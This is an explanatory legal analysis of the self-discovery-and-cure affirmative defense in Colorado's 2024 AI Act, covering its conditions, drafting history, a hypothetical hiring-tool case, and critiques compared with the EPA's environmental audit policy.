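# The Colorado AI Act's affirmative defense for violations a company finds and cures itself

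## The Colorado AI Act and the place of the defense in it

The Colorado AI Act of 2024 contained an affirmative defense for companies that found and fixed their own violations. An affirmative defense lets a defendant escape liability even if the other side proves the violation, but the defendant has to prove the defense. A company sued by Colorado's attorney general would have had to prove that it had found the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, had fixed it, and otherwise complied with a recognized framework for managing the risks of AI. No company appears ever to have used the defense. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the 2024 law as "never implemented". Colorado delayed the Act in 2025, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), or the 2026 Act, replaces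 it from January 1, 2027 with a narrower law that does not include the defense.

Governor Jared Polis signed that original law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), on May 17, 2024. It was the first comprehensive AI statute in any US state, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law targeted discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. The attorney general never brought a case under it, so any account of how the defense would have worked has to rest on the law's wording and lawyers' readings of it.

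### Whom the Act covered, and what they had to do

The 2024 Act put duties on developers and deployers. A developer was a business that built an AI system, or deliberately changed one in a way that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. A deployer was a business that used a high-risk AI system. If an employer bought résumé-screening software from a vendor, the vendor was the developer and the employer was the deployer. An online lender that built and used its own credit model was both a developer and a deployer.

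A system was high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident, or was a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision was one that significantly affected whether the person got something, or its cost or terms, in one of eight areas: education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A system was a substantial factor if its output assisted the decision and could change the result, so even a score that a recruiter read but was free to ignore could count.

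The Act had many exceptions. Calculators, spreadsheets and spam filters fell outside it unless someone used them to make or substantially shape a consequential decision. Insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms counted as compliant, as did banks whose regulators imposed equivalent requirements. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law*, a law firm's summary from the month of signing, estimates that the exceptions took up nearly a quarter of the bill.

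Everyone the Act covered had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from any risk of algorithmic discrimination that they knew about or could reasonably have foreseen. The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact, on a ground such as age, race, sex or disability, that resulted from the use of an AI system. The definition excluded a company's use of a system solely to test itself for discrimination. This exclusion mattered because the defense depended on testing, and a test run that exposed a bias did not itself count as discrimination.

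The duty was to take reasonable care, so a lender did not violate the Act merely because its model turned out to disfavor older applicants. The lender violated the Act only if it had failed to take such care beforehand or had neglected one of the Act's more specific duties.

Most of those specific duties were paperwork. A developer had to give its deployers documentation covering the kinds of data used in training, the system's known limitations, how the developer had tested it for discrimination, and how a person should monitor it in use. It also had to publish a statement on the high-risk systems it offered and how it managed their risks. Deployers had more to do:

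- run a risk management program, and publish a statement of their own;
- complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification;
- check each system annually for discrimination;
- tell people before a high-risk system helped to decide about them;
- after an adverse decision, give the reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

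A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the program, the assessment and the published statement if it did not train the system on its own data and met certain other conditions. It still had to use reasonable care and notify consumers. A business offering any AI system meant to interact with consumers, high-risk or not, had to disclose that the system was AI unless that was obvious.

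The Act required a deployer's risk management program to be reasonable in light of outside standards, and it named two. The NIST AI RMF is a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the US Department of Commerce. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organizations manage their AI systems, and auditors can certify organizations against it. The affirmative defense also names both, so a large deployer that built its compulsory program around them had already done much of what the defense required. Developers did not have to maintain such a program, so for a company that only built AI systems, following a framework was extra work, done partly to qualify for the defense.

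### Enforcement and penalties

The defense was in section 6-1-1706, the enforcement section. Colorado had placed the Act inside its Consumer Protection Act, a 1969 statute. The attorney general and county district attorneys ordinarily share public enforcement of that statute, as a note by the Colorado Judicial Branch explains, and consumers can sue for damages. Under section 6-1-1706, however, only the attorney general could enforce the AI Act. Consumers had no private right of action, meaning they could not sue a company simply for violating it.

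A violation was a deceptive trade practice. Section 6-1-1706 uses the term "unfair trade practice", but the list it refers to uses "deceptive", as does the legislature's summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under either term, the remedies of the Consumer Protection Act applied, including injunctions and civil penalties.

The maximum penalty was $20,000 per violation. In the text that the legal database FindLaw gives as current in January 2025, each consumer or transaction involved counts as a separate violation. The maximum was $50,000 for a violation against an elderly person, also counted per person. Colorado amended this section in 2025, but the later version on Counsel Stack, another legal database, has the same amounts and counting rule. An employer that put 500 applicants through a screening tool without the required notice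 would therefore have faced a theoretical maximum of $10 million, and more if some of them were elderly. A court could have ordered far less, and the money would have gone to the state, not to the applicants.

A complete defense was valuable to a company facing penalties of that size. Section 6-1-1706 made violations a trade practice offense "except as provided in" the subsection that contained the defense. The natural reading is that a company that proved the defense had committed no such offense and therefore owed no penalty.

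### Two protections for two situations

The affirmative defense was one of two protections that the Act offered companies in a suit by the attorney general. The other was a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that a court accepts in a party's favor unless the other side disproves it. Shook, Hardy & Bacon called both "strong safe harbors". *SB 189*, Rice's comparison of the 2024 and 2026 laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, also groups them as safe harbors, though they served companies in quite different positions.

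| | Rebuttable presumption | Affirmative defense |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | A company that had complied with its duties | A company that had violated the Act |
| Which charge it met | Failure to use reasonable care | Any violation of the Act |
| What the company had to show | Compliance with its section of the Act and with any rules from the attorney general | Discovery and cure of the violation, and compliance otherwise with a recognized framework |
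| What the attorney general could do | Prove a lack of reasonable care anyway | Dispute the company's proof |
| Effect if it held | The charge of carelessness failed | The company escaped liability for the violation |

Shook, Hardy & Bacon called the presumption "somewhat circular" because a company had to establish that it had complied before it was presumed to have complied. This is right if the statute is read literally. The section that a developer had to comply with included the duty of reasonable care itself, and a company that has already proved reasonable care does not need a presumption of it. The legislature's summary supports a more sensible reading. It ties the presumption to "specified provisions" and lists them as the documentation, the impact assessment, the notices and the published statements. On that reading, a company that met these specific requirements was presumed to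 have met the vaguer requirement of reasonable care.

Even so, a company could easily lose the presumption. A lender that had done everything except the annual impact assessment for one model, for example, could not show that it had complied with its section, so the presumption would not apply. The lender could still argue that it had in fact been careful, but without the presumption. The attorney general could also sue over the missing assessment as a separate violation, and the presumption was no defense to that charge.

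The affirmative defense was designed for cases like that lender's. The lender could admit the violation and still win if its own internal review had found the gap, it had then completed the assessment, and it was otherwise following a recognized framework. The defense covered lapses in paperwork as well as failures of care. Nothing in the Act stopped a company from arguing in the same suit that it had taken reasonable care and that, if it had not, it had found and cured the failure.

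### Who had to prove it, and where it stopped

Subsection (4) of section 6-1-1706 put the burden of proof on the company. The company had to show that it had found the problem by one of the listed routes and had cured it, and the attorney general did not have to disprove either point. In practice, the company needed to keep dated records of complaints, tests and repairs, since without them it would have had little evidence to offer. The Act set no standard of proof, so the ordinary civil standard, more likely than not, would presumably have applied.

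Subsection (4) oddly required the company to demonstrate its case "to the attorney general", although the defense applied "in any action" the attorney general had begun, and defendants normally prove an affirmative defense to a court. Perhaps the drafters expected companies to make their case to the attorney general's office first, to head off a suit or end one early. A more worrying reading for companies is that the official bringing the suit would also judge the defense. That arrangement seems unlikely to have survived a challenge, but no court ever ruled on it.

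Subsection (5) limited both protections to suits that the attorney general brought under the Act, so they had no effect on claims under other law. If an employer discovered in March that its screening tool had been unfairly rejecting older applicants, and repaired the tool that month, the defense might have protected the employer from the attorney general. It would not have protected the employer from an applicant whom the tool had rejected in January and who sued under existing Colorado or federal employment discrimination laws, which the 2024 Act did not change.

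### The duty to report within 90 days

A company relying on the defense could not count on keeping the violation from the attorney general, because the Act separately required a deployer to notify the attorney general if it discovered that its high-risk system had caused algorithmic discrimination. The notice was due without unreasonable delay, and within 90 days at the latest. The exemption for small deployers did not cover this duty.

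The duty to give notice arose earlier for developers and required them to notify more parties. The 90 days began when the developer's own testing showed that a deployed system had caused discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so, or when a deployer sent the developer a credible report that it had. The developer then had to notify the attorney general and all known deployers and other developers of the system.

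These triggers overlapped heavily with the defense. To use the defense, a company had to discover the violation through testing, internal review or feedback from customers, and it would ordinarily learn of discrimination it had to report in the same ways. Curing the problem did not remove the duty to report. A vendor that found in March that its screening tool was marking down applicants with disabilities, and corrected it in April, still had to report by June. The attorney general might well have first learned of the problem from the vendor, and could then have asked whether the vendor had been careful enough before March. The vendor could have raised the defense only after that, if the attorney general sued.

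Not every violation triggered the reporting deadline. A company that found it lacked an impact assessment or website statement had not discovered discrimination, so it could correct the omission without telling anyone. A developer also did not have to report a bias under this rule if it caught the bias before anyone had deployed the system. Reporting discrimination did not amount to admitting a violation, because the Act punished carelessness rather than the discriminatory outcome itself.

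A 90-day notice could still cause problems for the company that sent it. The Act exempted from Colorado's open records law the risk policies, impact assessments and other documents that the attorney general could demand, but it did not do the same for the 90-day notices. Other exemptions might have covered them. If none did, a rejected applicant's lawyer could have requested the notice and used it in a discrimination suit, where the defense would not have helped the company.

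A company that failed to make the required disclosure within 90 days committed a separate violation. It also lost the presumption of reasonable care, because the legislature's summary lists that disclosure among the provisions a company had to follow to earn the presumption. It is less clear whether the company would also have lost the affirmative defense. The defense required compliance with a risk management framework, not with the rest of the Act, so a company that cured the original violation but never reported it could perhaps have kept its defense for that violation while remaining liable for the failure to report.

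## What a company had to prove, and how the conditions were drafted

The enacted text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*, set out the whole defense in one sentence, subsection (3) of section 6-1-1706. A developer, deployer "or other person" had a defense if it discovered and cured a violation as a result of feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and was "otherwise in compliance with" a recognized framework. Both conditions were required, so a company that found a violation in one of these ways and cured it promptly still had no defense if it followed no framework.

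### Discovery

Feedback counted if the company "encourages deployers or users" to provide it. A vendor that gave its customers a form for reporting odd results would have met this condition, even if the form did not mention bias, but a company that received a complaint without ever having invited comments probably would not have.

Employers and lenders had a further problem because the Act did not define "users", although it did define "consumer", its word for the person a decision concerned. A recruiter who works with a screening tool is plainly a user of it, but a rejected applicant who never saw the tool may not be. The applicant's complaint might therefore have fallen outside this route to the defense, even if the employer had asked for it.

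Adversarial testing and red teaming both involve attacking a system to make it fail or misbehave. The Act used both terms as NIST had "defined or used" them, so a company could have relied on NIST's ordinary usage where NIST gave no formal definition. An employer that submitted pairs of résumés, identical except for the graduation year, to see whether its tool marked down the older candidate would have had a fair claim to be doing adversarial testing. The claim would have been weaker for an employer that compared pass rates by age each quarter, but this hardly mattered in practice because the comparison would have counted as an internal review.

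"An internal review process" was the broadest route. The Act did not specify who had to carry out the review, how often or how thoroughly. It required deployers to check each high-risk system for discrimination every year, so a company could have qualified for the defense through a check it was already required to make. The Act also let an outside contractor do that annual check, which suggests that a hired auditor's findings would have counted as internal. The word "process" perhaps ruled out chance discoveries, such as an engineer noticing the fault while working on something else.

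Neither a press report nor a letter from a rejected applicant's lawyer fits any of these routes. A company in that position would have argued that the report only prompted it to look, and that its own review then discovered the violation. This argument would have been stronger if the article said only that some applicants suspected age bias, because a review that measured the bias would have discovered something. If the article had printed the pass rates, the review would only have confirmed what the company had already read.

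A company could also have argued that someone else's adversarial testing counted. The Act required that the company encourage the feedback and that the review be internal, but it did not specify who had to do the adversarial testing. A journalist who sends fake applications through a hiring tool is testing it adversarially, so on a literal reading, an employer that learned of its violation from that journalist could have claimed the defense. A court would probably have resisted this reading, since the other two ways of discovering a violation both depended on something the company itself had set up.

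### Cure

The Act did not define "cure" or set a deadline for curing a violation. This would have caused little trouble for most of the paperwork, since a deployer could publish a missing website statement or complete a skipped impact assessment. A missed consumer notice was harder to cure fully because the deployer had to give it before the decision. A lender that had already turned down 300 people without notice could start notifying new applicants on time, but it could only notify those 300 late.

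Past discriminatory decisions are much harder to cure. If a tool has wrongly rejected people, the company can repair the tool and reconsider their cases. The Act did not say whether a cure required both.

A company can argue that it only has to repair the tool. The violation was a failure to take reasonable care, so a company that has begun to take care has arguably cured it. The bill as introduced in the Colorado General Assembly supports this reading because it treated cure and mitigation as different things. It required the company to cure the violation and also to provide evidence that it had mitigated any harm the violation had caused. The legislature later removed the mitigation requirement.

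The attorney general could have replied that curing a wrong done to someone ordinarily means putting it right for that person. A better argument was that the penalty rules counted each affected consumer as a separate violation. An employer that had wrongly rejected 40 people might therefore have had 40 violations to cure, and new software would not have helped any of those people. The attorney general's position seems stronger because it rests on law in force rather than a discarded draft, but a court could reasonably have ruled either way.

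The defense set no deadline for the cure, so a company could in theory have found a bias in January and repaired it in December, but the delay would have been risky. The words "as a result of" apply to the cure as well as to the discovery, so a company that shelved its review and acted only when the attorney general's office called had arguably cured the violation as a result of the call rather than of the review. Each applicant the tool wrongly rejected after January could also have been a new violation, which the company could hardly have claimed to discover later because it already knew about the fault.

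### Compliance with a framework

The company also had to be "otherwise in compliance" with one of the following:

- the latest version of the NIST AI RMF "and" ISO/IEC 42001;
- another nationally or internationally recognized framework, if its standards were substantially equivalent to the Act's own requirements or stricter;
- a framework that the attorney general had designated and made public.

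The word "otherwise" helped the company, because a deployer that skips an impact assessment may well have departed from its framework as well as from the Act. Without "otherwise", the violation could have ruled out the defense meant to excuse it.

Summaries of the Act often replace the "and" in the first option with "or". This wrongly implies that a company can qualify under that option by following the NIST AI RMF without also adopting ISO/IEC 42001.

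The literal reading has good support. Section 6-1-1703(2), on the risk management program that deployers had to run, lists the same two documents and a third alternative, another recognized framework, and joins them with "or". Courts usually presume that different words in the same statute mean different things. It would also make some sense to ask more of a company that wants to escape liability for a violation than of one merely setting up its program.

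The result is still strange because a company that followed only the NIST AI RMF would fail the first option, while a company that followed a single, less well-known framework could qualify under the second if that framework was demanding enough. The first company could try to use the second option, but that option covers "another" framework, which most naturally means one not named in the first. The attorney general could have fixed this by designating the NIST AI RMF on its own under the third option. Without that designation, a cautious company had to follow both frameworks named in the first option.

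Under the second option, the other framework had to be compared with the Act's own requirements, which included consumer notices and appeals, rather than with the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. This made the option narrower than it looks, because a framework could be an excellent guide to managing risk inside a company without covering appeals. The word "substantially" left some room, but a company relying on this option would have had to defend the comparison in detail. The two documents in the first option did not have to pass this test.

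It is also hard to say what compliance with a voluntary framework means, because an organization can adopt some of the guidance and leave the rest without breaking any rule. For ISO/IEC 42001, a company could at least have produced an auditor's certificate, though the Act did not require one or say that one was enough. For the NIST AI RMF, it would presumably have had to show what it had done about each of the framework's recommendations, and a court would then have had to decide how many omissions were too many.

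The compulsory program under section 6-1-1703(2) had to be reasonable in light of the frameworks and of the deployer's size and complexity, the nature of its systems, and the sensitivity and volume of its data. The defense required compliance with a framework, with no adjustment for the company's circumstances. A company with 80 employees could therefore have run a modest program that was lawful but did not comply with the framework it was based on. A deployer small enough to be exempt from the program might have had no evidence of compliance.

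The company had to be in compliance with the "latest version" of the NIST AI RMF, and the Act allowed no grace period, so a new edition could have put a company out of compliance immediately. The Act also did not say whether the company had to follow the framework when the violation happened, when it found the violation, or only when it raised the defense. The present tense ("is otherwise in compliance") suggests the last, which would have let a company adopt a framework after the violation, though a court might well have thought that too generous.

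The attorney general could have filled many of these gaps. Section 6-1-1707 let the attorney general make rules on the requirements for the defense, including the process for recognizing other frameworks. Such a process might have turned the second option into an official list, whereas the statute alone let a company argue for any recognized framework it chose. Rules could also have defined what counted as a cure. But the Act provided only that the attorney general "may" make rules, and designating a framework was also discretionary. Without a rule or a designation, a company could plan only from the text of the statute.

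### How the conditions changed in 2024

The defense was in the bill from the start, but the legislature rewrote its conditions several times in the spring of 2024.

| Version | Ways to discover the violation | What the company then had to do | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced bill | Encouraged feedback; adversarial testing or red teaming | Cure it within 60 days, notify the authorities, give evidence that it had mitigated any harm | NIST AI RMF, another recognized framework, or a designated one |
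| Amendment L.001 | The same, plus internal review | The same | NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, another recognized framework, or a designated one |
| Senate-passed text | As in L.001 | Nothing | As in L.001 |
| House committee text | As in L.001 | Cure it | As in L.001 |
| House-passed and enacted text | As in L.001 | Cure it | As in L.001, but another recognized framework had to match or exceed the Act's requirements |

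To use the defense under the introduced bill, a company had to encourage feedback, even if it found the violation through red teaming. Internal review did not count as a means of discovery, so a company whose compliance staff found a violation in a routine audit would have had no defense unless the audit amounted to adversarial testing. Within 60 days of discovering the violation, the company also had to cure it and notify the attorney general or a district attorney of the cure, with evidence that it had mitigated any harm.

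Amendment L.001, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* for the Senate Judiciary Committee, replaced the entire text of the bill. It made feedback the company had encouraged one of three routes and added internal review as another. It also introduced ISO/IEC 42001, adding the standard to the section on deployers' programs with "or" and to the defense with "and". The drafter may have chosen each word deliberately, or perhaps nobody compared the two passages. The "and" stayed in every later version, although the House amended the next line.

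The committee may not have adopted L.001 exactly as drafted, but the Colorado General Assembly's Senate-passed text, which includes amendments from May 2 and 3, 2024, has the same three routes and the same framework clause almost word for word.

The Senate-passed text does not require a company to cure the violation. A company that found a bias in its own hiring tool and left the tool running would have had a complete defense, provided that it followed a framework. The omission looks accidental, though this is a guess from the wording, since the bill gives no reason. L.001 had put the cure, the 60 days, the notice and the evidence into a single paragraph, and the Senate's version of the defense is essentially L.001 without that paragraph. Someone who wanted to remove the deadline and the reporting could easily have removed the cure too. The summary at the front of the bill still referred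 to measures to "discover and correct" violations, but only because it described the introduced version.

The Senate also removed a separate, temporary cure period that had been in both the introduced bill and L.001. Until June 30, 2026, an attorney general or district attorney who thought an opportunity to cure was warranted would have had to send the company a notice of violation and allow it 60 days to fix the problem before suing. After that date, the official could have chosen whether to offer that opportunity. The cure period would have helped a company that learned of its violation from an outsider, which the defense did not.

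That text was also the first to give the attorney general specific power to make rules on the defense. Earlier versions gave only a general rulemaking power. Perhaps the Senate meant to leave details such as deadlines to the attorney general. But if the attorney general had then adopted a 60-day deadline, a company could have objected that the legislature had considered that deadline and removed it.

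The House repaired the gap in two steps. Between the Senate's final amendments on May 3 and the start of House floor action on May 7, the House State, Civic, Military, and Veterans Affairs Committee restored the cure by adding the words "and cures" after "discovers", as the Colorado General Assembly's House committee text shows. The committee did not restore the deadline, the notice of cure or the evidence of mitigation. The House then added the equivalence test for other frameworks through a floor amendment on May 7 or 8, and made the same change to the section on deployers' programs, as the Colorado General Assembly's House-passed text shows. Neither text includes reasons for the changes. The enacted conditions match those in the House-passed text except for numbering.

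The final bill made it easier for a company to qualify by finding a violation itself and required less of the company afterwards, but it set stricter requirements for the company's risk management framework. The bill kept the separate duty to report discrimination within 90 days, though the report did not have to include evidence that the company had fixed anything.

### A hiring tool with two faults

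A hypothetical employer in Denver with 300 staff uses an AI tool to screen job applicants. Of 400 applicants, 200 are aged 50 or over. The tool passes 60 of these older applicants (30%) and 100 of the 200 younger ones (50%). During its annual review in March, the employer discovers this gap and also finds that nobody ever completed the impact assessment the Act required.

The missing assessment is itself a violation. This example assumes the attorney general could also prove that the gap in pass rates involved both an unlawful impact and a lack of care. The employer therefore needs the defense for each fault.

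Suppose the employer follows both the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. In April it completes the assessment, finds that the tool has been marking down applicants with long careers, corrects the tool and retests it. A recruiter then reconsiders the 140 older applicants whom the tool rejected, and the employer interviews those who should have passed. It keeps dated records of all this. If the attorney general sues in September, the defense should succeed for both violations. If the employer had followed only the NIST AI RMF, the outcome would probably have depended on whether the word "and" requires a company to follow both.

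Now suppose that a newspaper had published the pass rates in February and the employer ran its review because of the article. The employer learned of the gap from the newspaper, so the defense probably fails for the discrimination, however quickly and thoroughly the employer corrects it. The defense should still cover the problem with the impact assessment, because the article did not mention it and the employer found it through its own review.

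The outcome would be different if a university researcher had found the gap in January and told nobody, and the employer had then found it independently in March. The Act's test was how the company had learned of the violation, so it did not matter that someone else had known first.

The last variation involves no newspaper or researcher. The employer corrects the tool and completes the assessment in April, but it doesn't revisit the 140 rejections because it has already filled the jobs. The defense covers the missing assessment, but it is unclear whether it covers the discrimination. At the younger applicants' pass rate, 100 older applicants would have passed instead of 60, so the fault may have caused about 40 of the rejections. The employer would argue that it had cured its lack of care, and the attorney general would argue that it had done nothing for those 40 applicants.

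The employer could also argue that the Act already entitled every rejected applicant to an appeal, though applicants who did not know the tool was faulty had little reason to use one. The employer could not easily tell which 40 of the 140 applications the fault had affected, so it would have had to review all of them again to be sure of the defense.

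## Objections to the defense, and the evidence on rewarding self-policing

The main argument for the defense is that a company that tests its AI system for discrimination may end up with written proof that the system discriminates. Before the Denver employer ran its annual review, it could have argued that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the gap in pass rates. Afterwards it had a written record of the gap, which a rejected applicant's lawyer could request, and a duty to tell the attorney general within 90 days. The Act's exclusion for self-testing would not have helped, because it covered the test run and not the real decisions that the test had shown to be biased.

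An invented example shows how, without a reliable defense, testing a model and reporting the result can raise a company's expected penalty. Suppose a lender's carelessness has led its model to wrongly refuse 40 people, making the maximum penalty $800,000, and the attorney general has a one in 20 chance of finding out unaided. If the lender never tests the model, its expected maximum penalty is $40,000. If it tests the model and reports the result, and the attorney general sues half the companies that report, the figure is $400,000. A reliable defense would bring that $400,000 close to zero. A real lender would also consider the people its model would keep wrongly refusing, which is a reason to test even without a defense.

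One objection is that the Act already required deployers to check their systems every year, so the state had no need to reward them for it. But a thorough check is much harder to require than a basic one. A deployer that preferred to find nothing could have compared pass rates for a single job and stopped there. The defense therefore offered the most to deployers willing to check more thoroughly than they had to, and to developers, who weren't required to run an annual check.

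### Who criticized the clause

Most published criticism was of the whole Act, and hardly anyone wrote about the defense on its own. In the American Financial Services Association's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), sixteen business groups complained to Governor Polis that the bill had gone through the legislature in under four weeks and created new risks for companies across many sectors. They did not mention the defense. When BSA, a software industry group, marked up the Colorado General Assembly's text in December 2024, it rewrote several definitions and cut the developers' duty to report discrimination, but apparently left the defense unchanged.

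Civil liberties groups also mostly objected to other parts of the Act. The digital rights group EFF wanted Colorado to remove the rebuttable presumption and let consumers sue, but did not ask for any change to the defense. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy organization EPIC, includes the duty of care and the impact assessments in its list of what was lost when the Act was repealed, but not the defense.

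The exception was a coalition of thirteen labor, consumer and civil rights groups. In a letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024), they urged Colorado to eliminate "unnecessary and overbroad" presumptions and affirmative defenses that let companies "escape accountability". In slides for the legislature's AI task force, titled *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, the coalition called the "right to cure" too broad, presumably meaning the affirmative defense, since the enacted Act contained no other right to cure. The coalition wanted to limit it to companies that could show the violation was accidental, affected fewer than 100 consumers, and would not have been uncovered by reasonable diligence.

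If Colorado had changed nothing else, the diligence condition would have left the defense covering almost no violations. The Act's main duty was to take reasonable care, and a company that could not have found a problem through reasonable diligence had probably not breached that duty. A missing impact assessment would not have qualified either, because any company could have found it by looking. But the coalition also wanted to replace the duty of care with a flat ban on selling or using discriminatory systems. A careful company can still violate a flat ban, and the narrowed defense would have protected such a company.

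The groups do not seem to have considered the defense the Act's worst fault. *What You Need to Know About Colorado's AI Law* (2025), which Consumer Reports published seven months after signing the letter, lists the defense among the features that kept the law's burden on business low. It asks legislators to remove the rebuttable presumption, but not to remove or narrow the defense. By then the groups were trying to save the Act from delay, so they may have found it useful to point to a concession that companies already had.

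### Objections on behalf of consumers

The coalition's complaint about accountability is strongest where people never learn that a company has wronged them. A company could have found a bias, repaired its tool and escaped all penalties without telling the applicants it had rejected. The 90-day report did not go to applicants, who could hardly use their right to sue under discrimination law without knowing they had grounds. The coalition says in its slides that, more generally, people often do not know which companies use automated decisions.

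Abolishing the defense would not have solved this, because applicants received no share of the penalties, although a suit might have brought the facts into the open. It would have been better to make the defense conditional on the company notifying and compensating the people affected. The bill as introduced went partly in this direction by requiring evidence of mitigation. The legislature dropped that requirement, and its absence seems to be the clause's most serious weakness for consumers.

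Another objection is that a company can comply with a framework only on paper. It could appoint the right committees and write the right policies while its hiring tool went on rejecting older applicants. No consumer group seems to have raised this objection to the clause, but a law firm that advises companies came close. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) welcomes the change from "papering defenses through assessments and risk frameworks" to clearer rules.

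That would not have been enough for the defense, because the company also had to find the violation and cure it. The framework condition had the narrower purpose of excluding a company that ignored risk in general but happened to catch one fault, and it may have served that purpose badly. A small company with a careful engineer but no written policies would have failed the condition, while a large one with a compliance department would probably have passed even if nobody took its policies seriously.

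A company that learned of a fault from an applicant's complaint could also easily have commissioned an internal review the next day and claimed that the review had found the fault. The coalition feared similar behavior under other parts of the Act. In Colorado Public Radio's *As Colorado refines its law on AI discrimination* (2024), Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports cites a 2023 New York City law that required bias audits of some hiring software. Few employers complied, according to a Cornell University study, because most decided for themselves that the law did not cover their tools.

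The New York problem concerned coverage, so it is only a loose parallel. The burden of proof gave Colorado some protection against false claims, but a company's evidence would all have come from its own files. The attorney general could have demanded documents and questioned staff, but would often have had no independent account of who knew what in March. Requiring a company to notify the attorney general when it discovered a violation of any kind would have made a false claim much harder to sustain.

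### Objections on behalf of business

The business groups' main complaint was that the defense did not give them time to fix a violation before being sued. The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce's *2024 Legislative Session Recap* (2024) states that the Act "does not include an opportunity for businesses to cure a violation". This is wrong if read literally, since the defense required a cure, but the Chamber presumably meant a chance to cure after a warning and before a suit. The statement suggests that the Chamber gave little weight to a defense that a company could formally use only after being sued.

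In December 2024, *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and Colorado Chamber of Commerce, 2024) proposed requiring the attorney general to notify a company before suing it, describing the violation and the steps needed to cure it. The company would then have had 90 days to comply. Champoux (2024) presented this change to the task force as one of five key proposals in *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*. The three business associations argued that a cure period would encourage compliance instead of punishing companies that had acted in good faith under a new and technical law.

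The associations' draft kept the defense alongside the 90-day cure period, but moved it to a later subsection. Companies would rarely have needed it, because a company that could cure a violation within 90 days would never have reached court. The associations also wanted to remove the duty to report discrimination, arguing that forcing a company to report itself "may be legally problematic". With all three changes, a company could have found a bias, kept quiet about it, and still had 90 days to cure it if the attorney general noticed.

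A guaranteed notice period is far more predictable than the defense, and it helps a company that learns of its violation from an outsider. But it gives the company almost no reason to look for violations itself, since it can wait for a notice and then repair whatever the notice describes. The defense rewarded only companies that had looked. Few violations by hiring or lending software are visible from outside, so a state that relies on notices alone will probably learn of only a small share of them.

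Business groups could also have objected that the company had to prove the defense, which was costly even for an honest company with good records, but they do not seem to have pressed the point. The objection is weak because the company knows how it found the problem and the attorney general does not, so it is hard to see who else should have carried the burden. The early timing problem was also less severe in practice, because an attorney general who saw a convincing defense during the investigation had good reason not to sue.

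Vagueness is a better objection. The attorney general was the only official who could clarify the defense, by making rules on what counted as a cure or as compliance with a framework, but the business groups that wanted more clarity also wanted to limit that power. In its letter, the American Financial Services Association called the attorney general's broad rulemaking power a further source of uncertainty, and the three associations wanted to bar any rule that added to the statute's requirements.

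The most serious objection is that the defense left companies open to other lawsuits. The argument for the defense was that testing creates evidence that could be used against a company, but it protected the company only against the attorney general. A rejected applicant could still sue and ask for the internal review. The Act preserved attorney-client privilege for documents a company gave the attorney general. But a company that relied on its review in court to prove the defense would probably have had to disclose it, and might have had to give up any privilege it had.

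The legislature could have closed this gap by keeping the reviews secret from private plaintiffs or giving companies immunity from their suits. Some states, including Colorado, did something similar for environmental audits in the 1990s. For AI, either step would have taken existing rights away from the people the Act was meant to protect. It seems better to accept an incomplete defense. A company that faced large state penalties but mostly small claims from individuals would still have gained a good deal from it.

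### Evidence from environmental law

Nobody can measure whether Colorado's defense would have made companies search harder for violations, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered a similar incentive since 1995. Its Audit Policy reduces penalties for companies that find and fix their own environmental violations. To qualify, a company must discover the violation voluntarily, disclose it promptly, correct it and prevent it from happening again. The policy is a guideline for EPA officials, whereas Colorado's defense was a statutory right.

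| | EPA Audit Policy | Colorado defense |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Voluntary; monitoring that the law already requires does not count | Encouraged feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, probably including the compulsory annual check |
| Disclosure | Prompt, to the EPA | Not a condition of the defense |
| Correction | Within 60 days | No deadline |
| Recurrence | The company must prevent it | No condition |
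| Serious actual harm | Excluded from the policy | Not excluded |
| Reward | A reduced penalty, or none, for the seriousness of the violation | No liability for the violation |

Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* describes the policy as eliminating or reducing civil penalties for violations found through a documented self-audit. But those reductions apply to the part of a penalty that reflects how serious the violation was, not the part that recovers what the company gained by not complying, such as the money it saved by delaying new equipment. Colorado made no such distinction, so a lender that saved money by omitting its impact assessments for two years, then found and cured the omission, would have owed nothing.

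The EPA has presented the policy as a success, on little evidence. According to Stafford's *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* (2007), the agency's only formal evaluation was a voluntary survey in 1999 of a small number of companies that had disclosed violations. Unsurprisingly, most respondents were pleased with the policy. The survey did not cover companies that stayed away, and it cannot show whether those that came forward would have found their violations without the policy.

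Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big field, small potatoes*, accept the case for rewarding audits, which is that companies can audit themselves more cheaply and effectively than regulators can, but hold back because the results may be used against them. They compared the violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and they doubted the agency's claim of success. Some of the difference may arise because inspectors tend to look for serious violations. Even so, it is what one would expect if companies reported minor violations, such as late paperwork, and didn't report more serious ones.

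Whether companies report themselves may also depend on how likely they think they are to be caught, but the evidence is mixed. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* (Stretesky, 2006), a case-control study, compared companies that had disclosed violations with companies that had not. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement actions made a company more likely to disclose violations. Other researchers have found that facilities were more willing to report themselves after a recent inspection or prosecution.

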